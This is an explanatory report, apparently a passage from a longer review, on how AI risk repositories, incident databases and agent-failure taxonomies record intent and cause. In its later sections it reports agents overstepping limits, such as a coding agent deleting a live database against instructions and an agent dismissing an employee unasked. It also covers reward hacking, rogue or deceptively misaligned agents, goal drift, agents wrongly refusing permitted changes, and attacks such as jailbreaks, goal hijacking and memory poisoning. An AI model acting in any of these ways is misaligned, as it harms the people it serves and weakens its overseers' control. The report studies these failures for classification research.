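The supplement to the 2026 paper breaks down the risks by all three fields at once. It rounds the figures and hides those below 2 per cent, but adding up the rest and checking them against the totals gives a rough picture of how entity and intent combine:

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 6% |
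| AI | 9% | 20% | 13% |
| Other | 3% | 5% | 12% |

Sources attribute about two-thirds of the intentional risks to people and about a quarter to AI systems. Most of the risks they attribute to people are intentional, while most of those they attribute to AI systems are either unintentional or have no specified intent.

The "AI, intentional" risks are heavily concentrated in a few subjects. The next table gives the four clearest combinations of entity and intent for seven of the repository's 24 subdomains. The remaining risks in each row have "other" in at least one field. A dash marks a cell that the supplement leaves empty.

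| Subdomain | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 77% | – | – | 1% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 69% | 5% | – | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 2% | 8% | – | 64% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 1% | 15% | 3% | 50% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 2% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 1% | 4% | 51% | 6% |
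| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 1% | 5% | 67% | 8% |

The last two rows account for most of the "AI, intentional" risks in the repository. The first of these covers misaligned behaviour, including behaviour caused by reward hacking. Developers do not want such behaviour and often do not expect it, so much of it would be unintentional if judged by their goals. But the coders chose "AI, intentional" more than eight times as often as "AI, unintentional", so they must usually have judged intent by the system's goals.

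The definition of "intentional" refers to an outcome of an entity pursuing a goal, but it does not specify that this entity must be the one recorded in the entity field. Slattery and colleagues include among their examples of intentional risks an AI that someone has programmed to act deceptively, where the goal is the programmer's. "AI, intentional" could therefore mean that a system pursued its own goal or that it carried out a person's.

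In some entries coded "AI, intentional", the AI may well perform the action while the intention is a person's. This code applies to 7 per cent of the risks in the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, although the subdomain is defined as people using AI to attack or to build weapons. It also applies to 7 per cent of the risks in the subdomain on disinformation and surveillance. Some of these entries might describe systems that choose their own targets, but the totals do not separate them from entries where a person holds the intention.

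The figure for dangerous capabilities is harder to explain. A capability, such as skill at persuasion, is something a system has, and it is not obvious what would make having it intentional. According to the supplement, developers may design such capabilities into a system, the capabilities may emerge unpredictably in training, or the system may acquire them through tools or from a user. If authors often meant that developers design them in, many entries should be coded "human, intentional", but almost none are. The most likely explanation is that the sources use words such as "deceive" and "manipulate", which imply a purpose, and a coder who follows the wording will attribute that purpose to the AI. These entries show that authors describe advanced AI as purposeful, but they are only weak evidence about whether it is.

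### How "other" changed

In the first version, "other" in the entity field covered causes that were ambiguous or were neither human nor AI. The 2026 definition adds interaction between humans and AI. But the repository's public web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still gave the older definition in June 2026, and so do the explanatory notes in the paper's supplement.

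The addition responds to a problem that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge: a choice between human and AI oversimplifies, because many risks emerge from the way people and systems interact. When a patient follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, the harm depends on both the advice and the patient's trust in it. The coders' choices for such risks varied. For overreliance and unsafe use, they chose human in 45 per cent of cases, AI in 23 per cent and "other" in 32 per cent. For loss of human agency, they chose "other" in 50 per cent of cases, and the rest divided almost evenly between human and AI.

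The share of entries coded "other" rose from 15 to 20 per cent after both the definition and the set of documents changed. Only recoding the old entries under the new definition could separate the two effects. The wider definition also makes the percentage harder to interpret, because "other" now combines risks that arise between people and machines, risks that involve no decision by either, such as the cosmic ray, and risks whose sources are vague. Only the first group is evidence of shared causation, and its size is unknown.

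Slattery and colleagues name several other limits. One person coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary. Two independent coders per risk would have reduced bias and error, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels. The timing field is based on a single moment of deployment, but developers now release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. The search excluded frameworks for a single sector, such as medical diagnosis, and those not in English. Including them might change the shares, since a framework for hospitals would probably cover overworked staff more than machines with goals of their own.

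### An Indian adaptation

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia et al., 2026) adapts the three fields for AI in Indian public services, starting with education and lending. It divides timing into development, deployment and usage, according to where a risk originates. This separates the risks of training a model on unrepresentative data, introducing it in an unsuitable place, and misusing it or trusting it too much.

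In Astra, the entity is either the AI system or the end user. Astra assigns design faults to the system and harm from intentional human action, such as making deepfakes, to the user. It has no separate level for developers. For example, a lender's model might reject rural borrowers because its developers trained it on the accounts of salaried city workers. If a source blamed the developers, an MIT coder would choose "human" as the entity, but in Astra the entity would be the AI system. Because of this difference, Astra's shares for the two entities could not be compared with MIT's, even if someone published them.

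Astra's intent field separates unintentional harm, such as a health chatbot spreading misinformation because of poor data, from intentional harm, such as state-sponsored disinformation. Aggarwal and colleagues include only risks that come from design flaws, and their practical test is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the risk. They leave out an autonomous weapon that kills the people it was built to kill, because it is working as designed. They include malicious deepfakes, because better safeguards could have prevented them. In Astra, the root cause of a malicious deepfake is therefore a flaw in the system, even though the responsible entity is the user.

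Aggarwal and colleagues also left the causal fields out of their general, cross-sector list of risks and kept them for the lists on each sector. They judged that assigning one entity, intent and time to a general category would be infeasible and could create ambiguities. The MIT results support this judgement in at least some cases. Sources present the centralisation of power as intentional 35 per cent of the time, as unintentional 33 per cent and as unclear or mixed 31 per cent, so any single label would misrepresent most of the entries in that category. Intent is easier to assign to a particular event if the record contains enough detail.

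## How do AI incident databases record intent and cause?

Editors of the AI Incident Database record who built a system, who used it and who was harmed, but usually not intent. Researchers and, more recently, a language model have added intent labels to the finished records using separate taxonomies.

A record normally starts from a news story. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of the database written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a case in which Starbucks introduced software that allocated shifts based on predicted customer numbers and was designed to prioritize cutting costs. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied so much that they had trouble planning their lives and finances. Starbucks chose the software on purpose but probably did not intend to make life harder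 for its staff. It might have foreseen the effect, but a newspaper article rarely shows whether it did.

### From news story to incident record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the procedure for the database's editors. An editor first files an article as a report, which is a piece of evidence with its own title and date. The editor then decides whether the article describes a specific event, whether someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether an AI system helped cause the harm or near harm.

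The last decision depends on a but-for test, which excludes an event if the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. The Starbucks case passes if managers scheduling by hand would have kept shifts steadier. If a company collects employee data for an AI project and leaks it through ordinary access controls, the leak fails the test because no AI component caused it.

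These rules leave out many failures that interest people who test AI agents. Editors count it as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. They also normally exclude errors confined to testing, so reward hacking is probably much more common than it appears from the records.

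For each qualifying event, the editor writes a title and a short description and fills in four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. In the AI Incident Database, for example, *Incident 36* covers a 2018 case in which a facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook a picture of the celebrity Dong Mingzhu on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. The record lists the Ningbo traffic police as both the alleged developer and deployer, and Dong as the harmed party.

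The developer and deployer fields identify the people and organisations behind a system, but not which of them was at fault. A deployer is anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. This definition covers both a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool and a criminal who clones a voice to defraud someone, so a count of deployers does not show how many were careless and how many committed a crime.

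Atherton and McGregor also offer three ways of looking at an incident, and note that they overlap:

- misuse, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm;
- failure, where a system does something harmful contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations;
- security, where an attacker exploits a vulnerability or unsafe permissions.

An incident in which an attacker persuades a support chatbot to hand over a customer's account fits all three. The Starbucks software is harder to place. Nobody attacked it or used it to harm workers, and it worked as designed, so it counts as a failure only if employees could reasonably expect steadier hours.

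Atherton and McGregor advise that a description should usually omit "the editor's interpretation of intent", and they also warn against speculating about motives. This fits the database's role, which is to record public allegations without ruling on them, but it makes intent harder to classify later. A description of a voice-cloning scam makes the purpose obvious, but anyone classifying a case like Starbucks has to go back to the original articles.

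*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. One taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes such as biased data. Its annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", so readers can tell established causes from suspected ones. None of the intent fields has a similar marker, though CSET's first scheme had an "unclear" level.

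### CSET's two schemes

CSET's first scheme had a field for the "probable level of intent". According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators chose "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one person or organisation responsible for it expected. They chose "accident" if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "unclear" if the evidence was thin or contradictory. Of 100 incidents, they labelled 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected.

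The annotators were judging whether the system's behaviour surprised the people in charge of it. The Starbucks software would probably count as "deliberate or expected" by this definition, since it scheduled shifts much as the company had planned, even if nobody at the company wanted the hardship it caused.

A separate field in the same scheme recorded causes inside the AI system, and annotators could choose more than one. They chose "specification" in 45 incidents, where the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. They chose "robustness" in 35, where a change in the environment or inputs made the system unsafe, and "assurance" in 16, where people could not adequately monitor or control it. Both fields therefore refer to human intentions, one through the label "deliberate or expected" and the other through "specification".

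In the second scheme, CSET replaced the intent field with a question about purpose: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page distinguishes three cases: (1) nobody designed the system to do harm, (2) someone designed it to do harm and it caused the harm they expected, or (3) someone designed it to do harm and it caused a different harm. A weapon that hits its target belongs to the second case, and one that hits a passing ambulance belongs to the third.

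The question includes systems that someone deployed to do harm, but its definition mentions only design. If a criminal uses a voice generator made for audiobooks to defraud people, an annotator would answer yes based on the question but no based on the definition. Since scams make up a large part of the database, that choice could change the totals considerably.

Intent does not affect whether CSET counts an event as AI harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), which sets out the framework behind CSET's scheme, requires only that someone or something suffered harm, or could have, and that the harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 qualifies because its model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not, because staff had failed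 to apply the brakes after maintenance.

The AI Incident Database's record of Norman shows why CSET separated purpose from harm. Researchers at MIT trained Norman, an image-captioning system, on descriptions of gruesome deaths to demonstrate that skewed data produces skewed output. One CSET annotator noted that the violent training data was intentional and that nobody was harmed. The researchers intended the captions to be disturbing, but no harm occurred that they could have intended.

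Annotators also recorded how far the system worked without people. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page describes three levels, which run from most to least autonomous:

1. The system operates independently, and no person oversees it at the time.
2. The system acts independently while a person watches and can override it in real time.
3. The system provides information or suggestions, and a person decides whether to act on them.

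The level is the closest either scheme comes to recording how a person and a system shared a decision, but it describes how they worked together, not who made the error. For example, a doctor might follow bad advice because a good system received the wrong data or because the system itself was bad. Both cases would be recorded at the third level.

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed the results. This takes time, and CSET covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 before it stopped.

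### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann drew on that work to describe six ways in which AI systems come to cause harm, three of them intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Intentional | Developers build the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Intentional | Users turn the system to harm against its developers' intentions | Users of the forum 4chan make celebrities' cloned voices say hateful things |
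| Attack | Intentional | An attacker interferes with the system | Hackers use prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | Unintentional | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates the hours of home care for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | Unintentional | People fail to catch the system's errors | Reviewers reject thousands of English tests after software flags 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious |
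| Integration harm | Unintentional | A working system has unwanted side effects where someone deploys it | Starbucks's scheduling software |

This arrangement makes clear whose intent counts. In harm by design, both the developer and the user normally want the harm. In misuse only the user does, and in an attack only the attacker does. Hoffmann separates them because they call for different remedies. Banning a product can stop harm by design, but it is a poor answer to misuse when most people use the product harmlessly.

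The boundary between the intentional and unintentional groups is less firm. Hoffmann acknowledges that intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle. Because outsiders rarely know what a company discussed before it introduced a system, Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Two company algorithms show how much classification can depend on evidence of what a company intended or foresaw. The South Korean internet company Naver allegedly altered its search rankings to favour its own services, which Hoffmann treats as harm by design. The erratic shifts that Starbucks's scheduling software gave workers are an integration harm. Both companies got roughly the behaviour they wanted from their software, and other people were harmed. But Naver allegedly meant to disadvantage competitors,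 whereas the erratic shifts at Starbucks were a by-product of saving money. An internal memo showing that Starbucks managers had predicted the disruption and gone ahead could move that case toward harm by design, even though the shifts themselves would be the same.

To test the categories, Hoffmann applied them to 200 incidents chosen at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89, far more than any other mechanism, and most incidents involved unintentional mechanisms. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not distinguish harm by design from misuse because the reports did not identify the underlying model. It was clear enough that someone intended harm, but not whether the developer did. A single field for intent would have hidden this uncertainty, because both categories count as intentional.

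The default toward "unintentional" also affects the totals, because it counts cases where nobody outside the company knows the intent along with cases where nobody meant harm. CSET's first scheme labelled the unknown cases "unclear". If its annotators had used Hoffmann's default instead, the share of accidents among their 100 incidents could have risen from 72 to 96 per cent on the same evidence.

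### What a language model made of 988 incidents

The MIT causal fields cover far more of the database than CSET's schemes do, because a language model assigned the labels. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page credits the work to Simon Mylius and gives totals for 988 incidents. The last column of the table shows the shares human coders found when they applied the fields to risks in published frameworks.

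| Field | Level | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of risks in the 2026 repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% | 42% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% | 38% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 560 | 57% | 35% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% | 30% |

The language model labelled intent "other" in only 12 of 988 incidents. This may be partly because particular events are likely to be clearer than general descriptions of risk. But CSET's annotators also worked with particular events, and they found intent unclear in 24 of 100. The two rates are not directly comparable because the incidents and definitions differ. Still, news reports seldom contain good evidence of intent, so it seems likely that the model often chose a definite label where a cautious person would not have.

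The page gives separate totals for each field and does not cross them, but the totals set a minimum for one combination. Every intentional incident must have a human, an AI system or something else as its entity. Suppose that all 281 human-caused incidents and all eight "other" incidents were intentional. That would still leave

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

intentional incidents whose entity can only be AI. The true number is higher if any of the human-caused incidents were accidents. So at least 13 per cent of all the incidents, and at least 31 per cent of the intentional ones, carry the combination "AI, intentional".

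Well over a hundred incidents are labeled "AI, intentional", but their subjects suggest that the label does not usually mean an AI system deliberately harmed people. In the repository of risks, most "AI, intentional" entries concern systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities. Both subjects belong to the domain on AI safety and failures, which contains 261 of the 988 incidents. Of those 261, 253 concern a lack of capability or robustness, such as a car that fails to see an obstacle. If each incident has one subdomain, at most eight can concern systems with their own goals or dangerous capabilities, so at least 119 of the "AI, intentional" incidents must concern something else.

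Malicious users cannaccount for all the intentional incidents either. The domain for malicious actors and misuse contains 283 incidents, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional ones fall outside it. Many of these probably involve a system that did what a company or public body set it up to do.

The Naver record shows how such a case could be labelled "AI, intentional". The ranking software placed some shops above others, so a classifier looking for the decision that caused the harm may choose "AI". The result was also an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which makes it "intentional", but the goal was Naver's. The label would then combine the software's action with the company's purpose.

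In Incident 36, the police meant to identify and shame jaywalkers, not to shame a woman whose face was on a bus. "AI, unintentional" fits the mistaken match well, but it would leave out the police's deliberate decision to shame people in public based on an automatic match. The classification depends on which step in the chain of events the classifier picks, as it did when Reason described the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster in two different ways.

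### Why the shares change between snapshots

The MIT AI Incident Tracker now publishes labels of this kind for the whole database, using a language model system run by Arcola AI. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*. Its maintainers report that the system agrees with expert consensus about as often as two experts agree with each other, but they advise readers to treat trends as indicative.

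An earlier version of the tracker's *Risk Classification Overview* classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, compared with 42 per cent of the 988 incidents. It attributed 426 incidents, or 35 per cent, to malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200. A later version reports that about half of incidents were intentional.

New incidents explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. In the earlier version, malicious actors accounted for 57 per cent of the incidents from 2025, a much larger share than in the collection as a whole. Between the version with 988 incidents and the one with about 1,200, the collection grew by about 230 incidents and the number of intentional incidents grew by roughly 200. If the older incidents had kept their labels, nearly nine in ten of the added ones would have to be intentional. The developers have revised the tool repeatedly after spot-checks,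 so it probably relabelled some of the older incidents.

The underlying records also change as editors add older events they had missed, attach new evidence and merge duplicates. Atherton and McGregor advise anyone using an export of the database to note the export's date and check important findings against the live site. Anyone citing a percentage from the tracker should give the date of the data and, ideally, the version of the classifier.

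The share of incidents that the tracker labels intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share it attributes to humans. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew as a share of incidents, while incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness shrank. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The simplest explanation is that convincing fakes became cheap to make and many people used them to deceive others.

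That doesn't mean AI systems fail less often. If a database contains 40 failures and 20 scams one year, and 60 failures and 90 scams the next, the share of failures drops from 67 to 40 per cent although their number has risen by half. Press coverage can produce a similar effect. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalists and so contains too many events that attract attention or fit current debates. A celebrity deepfake makes a better story than a scheduling program that slowly wears down a workforce, so integration harms are probably undercounted.

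Hoffmann's finding that most incidents are unintentional agrees with the labels for the 988 incidents but not with the tracker, which labels 51 per cent as intentional. The default for doubtful cases lowers Hoffmann's count of intentional incidents, and with a sample of 200, chance could explain some of the difference. The tracker's definition also makes it easier for an incident to count as intentional, because it only requires that the outcome was expected.

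### Collections and studies that ask something else

The OECD's incident monitor displays fields for industry, affected groups, type of harm, severity, the system's task and its degree of autonomy, but none for intent. In one entry from December 2026, a South Korean pupil used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams. The OECD describes this as a misuse of AI in its summary, but anyone counting such cases would have to search the text. The OECD's separate reporting form does include a question about cause.

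AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, likewise concentrates on harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), written for the repository, distinguishes nine types of harm. Annotators mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly report it, and as potential if the sources only indicate that it is reasonably likely. These labels depend on the evidence for the harm and apply equally to accidents and crimes.

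Researchers who needed information about causes have had to add it themselves. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) combines fields from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and other repositories, and adds others, including one for incident causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derives its categories from 202 privacy and ethics incidents in AIAAIC, and links types of incident to their causes and to the entities responsible at each stage of a system's life. Because the study covers only privacy and ethics incidents, its proportions would not apply to AI incidents in general.

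Some schemes replace the broad question about intent with a narrower one that reporters can answer more easily. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, has an "attacker's intent" field, where the reporter records whether there is evidence that someone purposely caused the incident by targeting the AI system's security. If a fraudster clones a voice with an ordinary commercial tool, the answer would be no, even if the fraud is obvious, because the fraudster has not attacked the tool.

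The codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, avoids states of mind almost entirely. Coders decide whether the use that led to the harm was in line with the system's intended purpose, a term borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. The Starbucks software was used in line with its purpose. People who make fake nude images with an app built to make them are also using it for its evident purpose. A coder would therefore not record misuse, even though both the developer and the user meant to do harm. A coder would record misuse if an office worker relied on a translation program for medical advice, which is outside the program's purpose, even though the worker meant no harm.

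## How do industry taxonomies of AI agent failures treat intent?

Taxonomies for securing AI agents mostly attribute intent to outside attackers, while those for debugging agents usually leave intent out and record where a run went wrong. Most taxonomies of both kinds have no separate category for an agent that considers an instruction and departs from it without an attacker's involvement. Such an agent would be the closest match to the technician who skips a step to get home on time.

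### Attackers and accidents in 2019

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a document by Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, already took the security approach. It lists 17 ways a machine learning system can fail, so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers can use the same vocabulary. It classifies a failure as intentional if an active adversary causes it while trying to subvert the system, for example to steal the underlying algorithm, and as unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

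The 11 intentional failures are all attacks. The six unintended ones include reward hacking, side effects and failure to cope with changed surroundings. A robot causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. In one experiment on changed surroundings, agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation no longer avoided it after researchers moved the lava slightly.

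The definition of "unintentional" fits some of these six failures better than others. The robot's behaviour is formally correct because it does what the reward specifies, but a classifier that misreads a foggy photograph, also on the list, gives a wrong answer. The six failures are alike in needing no attacker, so a reader can't tell from the label whether the system was pursuing the outcome.

In a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2019), Jesse Thompson suggested imagining the machine learning system as a team of people. Intentional failures are then things that outsiders do to staff, such as conning or bribing them. Unintentional failures are things that staff do for their own reasons or because of poor management, including incompetence and embezzlement. Embezzlement is deliberate, but it counts as "unintentional" here because no outsider is involved.

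Siva Kumar and colleagues considered rule-breaking by attackers, but not by the AI systems themselves. They recorded whether each attack violated the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation, and seven of the 11 did not. The people who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, only sent it messages, as any Twitter user could. Like the British railway workers who worked to rule, they caused trouble without any unauthorised access. The document therefore separates bad intent from unauthorised access when it describes people.

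### Safety and security in Microsoft's agent taxonomy

In its 2025 taxonomy for agents, Microsoft replaced this division with one between security and safety. The accompanying whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, defines a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. The whitepaper also separates novel modes, which occur only in agents, from existing modes, which occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

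| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, including loss of organisational knowledge | 6 modes, including agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 modes, including hallucinations | 10 modes, including memory poisoning |

Bryan and colleagues found the modes through a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. According to Microsoft, its red team first catalogued failures in the company's own agents, then other teams checked the list and outside practitioners helped refine it. The analysis also covered systems that researchers were still developing, so the taxonomy includes some predictions. It does not report how often each failure occurs.

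Both definitions refer to the consequences of a failure, not to anyone's intent, but most of the security modes involve an attacker. One exception is excessive agency, in which an agent has too little direction and does more than anyone expected. In the whitepaper's example, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee without consulting the manager.

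One of the safety modes Bryan and colleagues list is "prioritization leading to user safety issues". For example, an agent that has to add new entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the old ones. They attribute such behaviour to a lack of robust safeguards. In another mode, a user discussing a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

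In Reason's terms, the agent that deletes the table makes a mistake, because it acts on a wrong understanding of the request. The other two agents are closer to what he calls mistaken improvisation, since the examples include no rule against what they did. None of the three departs from an instruction it had interpreted correctly.

The whitepaper treats misalignment as an effect of failures, not as a failure mode. An agent is misaligned if it deviates to pursue "an intent and purpose not desired by the user or creator". According to Bryan and colleagues, this can happen benignly, through problems in data or models, or deliberately, through an attack, so "deliberately" refers to the attacker. They list misalignment as a possible effect of several attacks. For the failure mode that includes the deleted database entries, they list only harm to users and loss of trust. This omission is surprising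 because the agent deleted the entries in pursuit of its objective, and its users presumably wanted to keep them.

One safety mode, "user impersonation", does use the language of intent for an agent, which "intentionally or deliberately" poses as a human. But in the example, an organisation sets up agents to impersonate its staff and arrange their meetings, so the intention is the organisation's.

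In June 2026, Microsoft added seven failure modes:

- agentic supply chain compromise;
- goal hijacking;
- inter-agent trust escalation;
- visual attacks on agents that use a computer's graphical interface;
- session context contamination;
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture.

None of them is defined as an agent departing from its instructions without an attacker. Goal hijacking requires an adversary to redirect the agent. Disclosure comes closest, because an agent whose developers had told it to keep details of how it works private would break that instruction by revealing them, even to someone who was merely curious. But Microsoft includes disclosure because the details help attackers, and its description does not depend on whether the agent had such an instruction.

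### Rogue agents on the OWASP list

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), from a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, includes some failures that don't require an attacker. The first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, does require one. But tool misuse includes cases where an agent stays within its permissions and uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for example by deleting valuable data. A cascading failure, in which one fault spreads through several agents, can begin with a hallucination as well as with malicious input.

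The tenth entry in OWASP's list is Rogue Agents. Its definition covers "malicious or compromised AI agents" that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope, as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the list's review board. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) instead associate the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" in the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

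Their example is a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. The agent departed from its instructions without a known attacker, which fits the description in the launch post. But the incident fits the definition only if the agent was malicious, and that is hard to establish from the deletion.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, says that an attack may start the deviation but that an agent is rogue because of how it behaves afterwards. The summary lists reward hacking among the common patterns and gives the example of an agent that minimises costs by deleting a company's backups. In 2019, reward hacking came first on the list of unintended failures, which involve no attacker. Six years later it appears under an entry whose definition begins with "malicious". The two schemes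 could classify the same behaviour in almost opposite ways because one is based only on an outsider's intent and the other on the agent's conduct.

The security company Trend Micro had argued in 2024 that intent was particularly useful for understanding rogue AI. It separated "malicious rogues", which someone designs to attack, from systems that go rogue because of a human or AI accident. The OWASP entry does not separate the two, which affects any count based on it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns OWASP's codes to 451 incidents, with an average of 2.14 codes per incident. Its rule for Rogue Agents includes agents that an adversary operates, so an agent that carries out a criminal's orders could receive the same code as one that deceives its legitimate owner. As with "AI, intentional" in the MIT scheme, a count of Rogue Agents incidents would combine cases where the purpose is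 a person's with cases where it might be the system's.

Other recent security taxonomies separate these cases more clearly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) groups threats to an agent's goals and its record of progress under one heading, with separate entries for goal hijacking by an adversary, reward hacking, and strategic and deceptive misalignment.

*AgentDoG2* (2026) goes further, with a category called "endogenous goal drift". It applies when an agent has clear goals, constraints and budgets, and there is no evidence of dominant outside manipulation, but the agent's visible plans prioritize a local objective or expand its reach. One subtype covers an agent that keeps working or checking its results after it has met the conditions for stopping. Another category covers an agent that wrongly assumes its self-set subgoals carry wider permissions than the original task.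 This wrong assumption resembles a mistake about the rules, while continuing past a clear stopping point could be closer to a violation.

This is the closest these security schemes come to a category for the hurried technician's conduct, but an investigator who misses a well-hidden attack could wrongly record it as goal drift. The category also depends on visible plans, which may not show whether the agent disregarded the limit or had lost track of it.

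### Failures sorted by where a run went wrong

Engineers who debug agents need to know which step to repair, and they usually work from traces, which are records of what an agent wrote and did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. They derived its 14 failure modes by closely analyzing 150 traces, and tested the definitions by having experts label traces independently. The experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The resulting data set contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

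Problems with a system's specification or design account for 44.2 per cent of the failures, "inter-agent misalignment" for 32.3 per cent and poor checking of the work for 23.5 per cent. "Misalignment" here mostly means poor coordination and communication, and has little to do with unwanted goals. For example, one agent may ignore another's input or proceed without asking for clarification.

The mode whose name sounds most like a violation is "disobey task specification". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents, describes this mode as ignoring explicit instructions and reports a share of 11.8 per cent for it. But the mode covers any failure to follow a task's requirements, so it would include both an agent that lost the instruction to run a test and one that chose not to run it.

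MAST also doesn't separate attacks from accidents. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, links the mode "task derailment" to both hallucinations and several kinds of attack. Using one mode for both makes sense for debugging, because the agent has left its task in every case. But a count of derailments would not show how many an attacker had caused.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors of single agents and groups of agents into reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination errors. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues used this taxonomy to annotate 148 traces from information searches and software repairs, and found 841 errors. "Instruction non-compliance" is a type of reasoning error and is grouped with badly formatted output. The two types together account for 353 of the errors, or 42 per cent, so this figure does not show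 how often agents failed to comply with instructions.

Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on the length of its output, to produce more errors. In one trace, the agent's instructions limited it to printing 500 characters, but it printed an entire document. The annotation for this is "context handling failure", a label for failures to retain context or instructions. The agent may well have lost track of the limit. It may also have remembered the limit and printed everything because the full text was useful for the repair, and the act alone does not show which happened.

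*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents interact with their surroundings, such as databases and file systems. It examined 142 failed traces from three OpenAI models on five sets of tasks, and marked the first step that went wrong in each trace. Its taxonomy has six failure modes. Two concern exploration, in which the agent fails to find the information it needs, and these account for 27 to 30 per cent of failures, depending on the model. Three concern exploitation, in which the agent has the information but uses it incorrectly. In the sixth, the agent reaches its limit on turns or text.

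"Domain rule violation", one of the exploitation failures, was more common in airline bookings than in the other task sets. It accounted for 21 per cent of the airline failures with GPT-4.1, 42 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini and 50 per cent with o3. The rule that agents broke most often restricted changes to reservations based on the cabin, the customer's membership status and when the customer bought the ticket.

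These are shares of failures, so they do not show that o3 broke rules more often than the other models. The category is also broader than Reason's violations because it includes agents that wrongly refuse a permitted change. An employee who refuses an upgrade because they misread the policy has made a mistake but not defied the policy.

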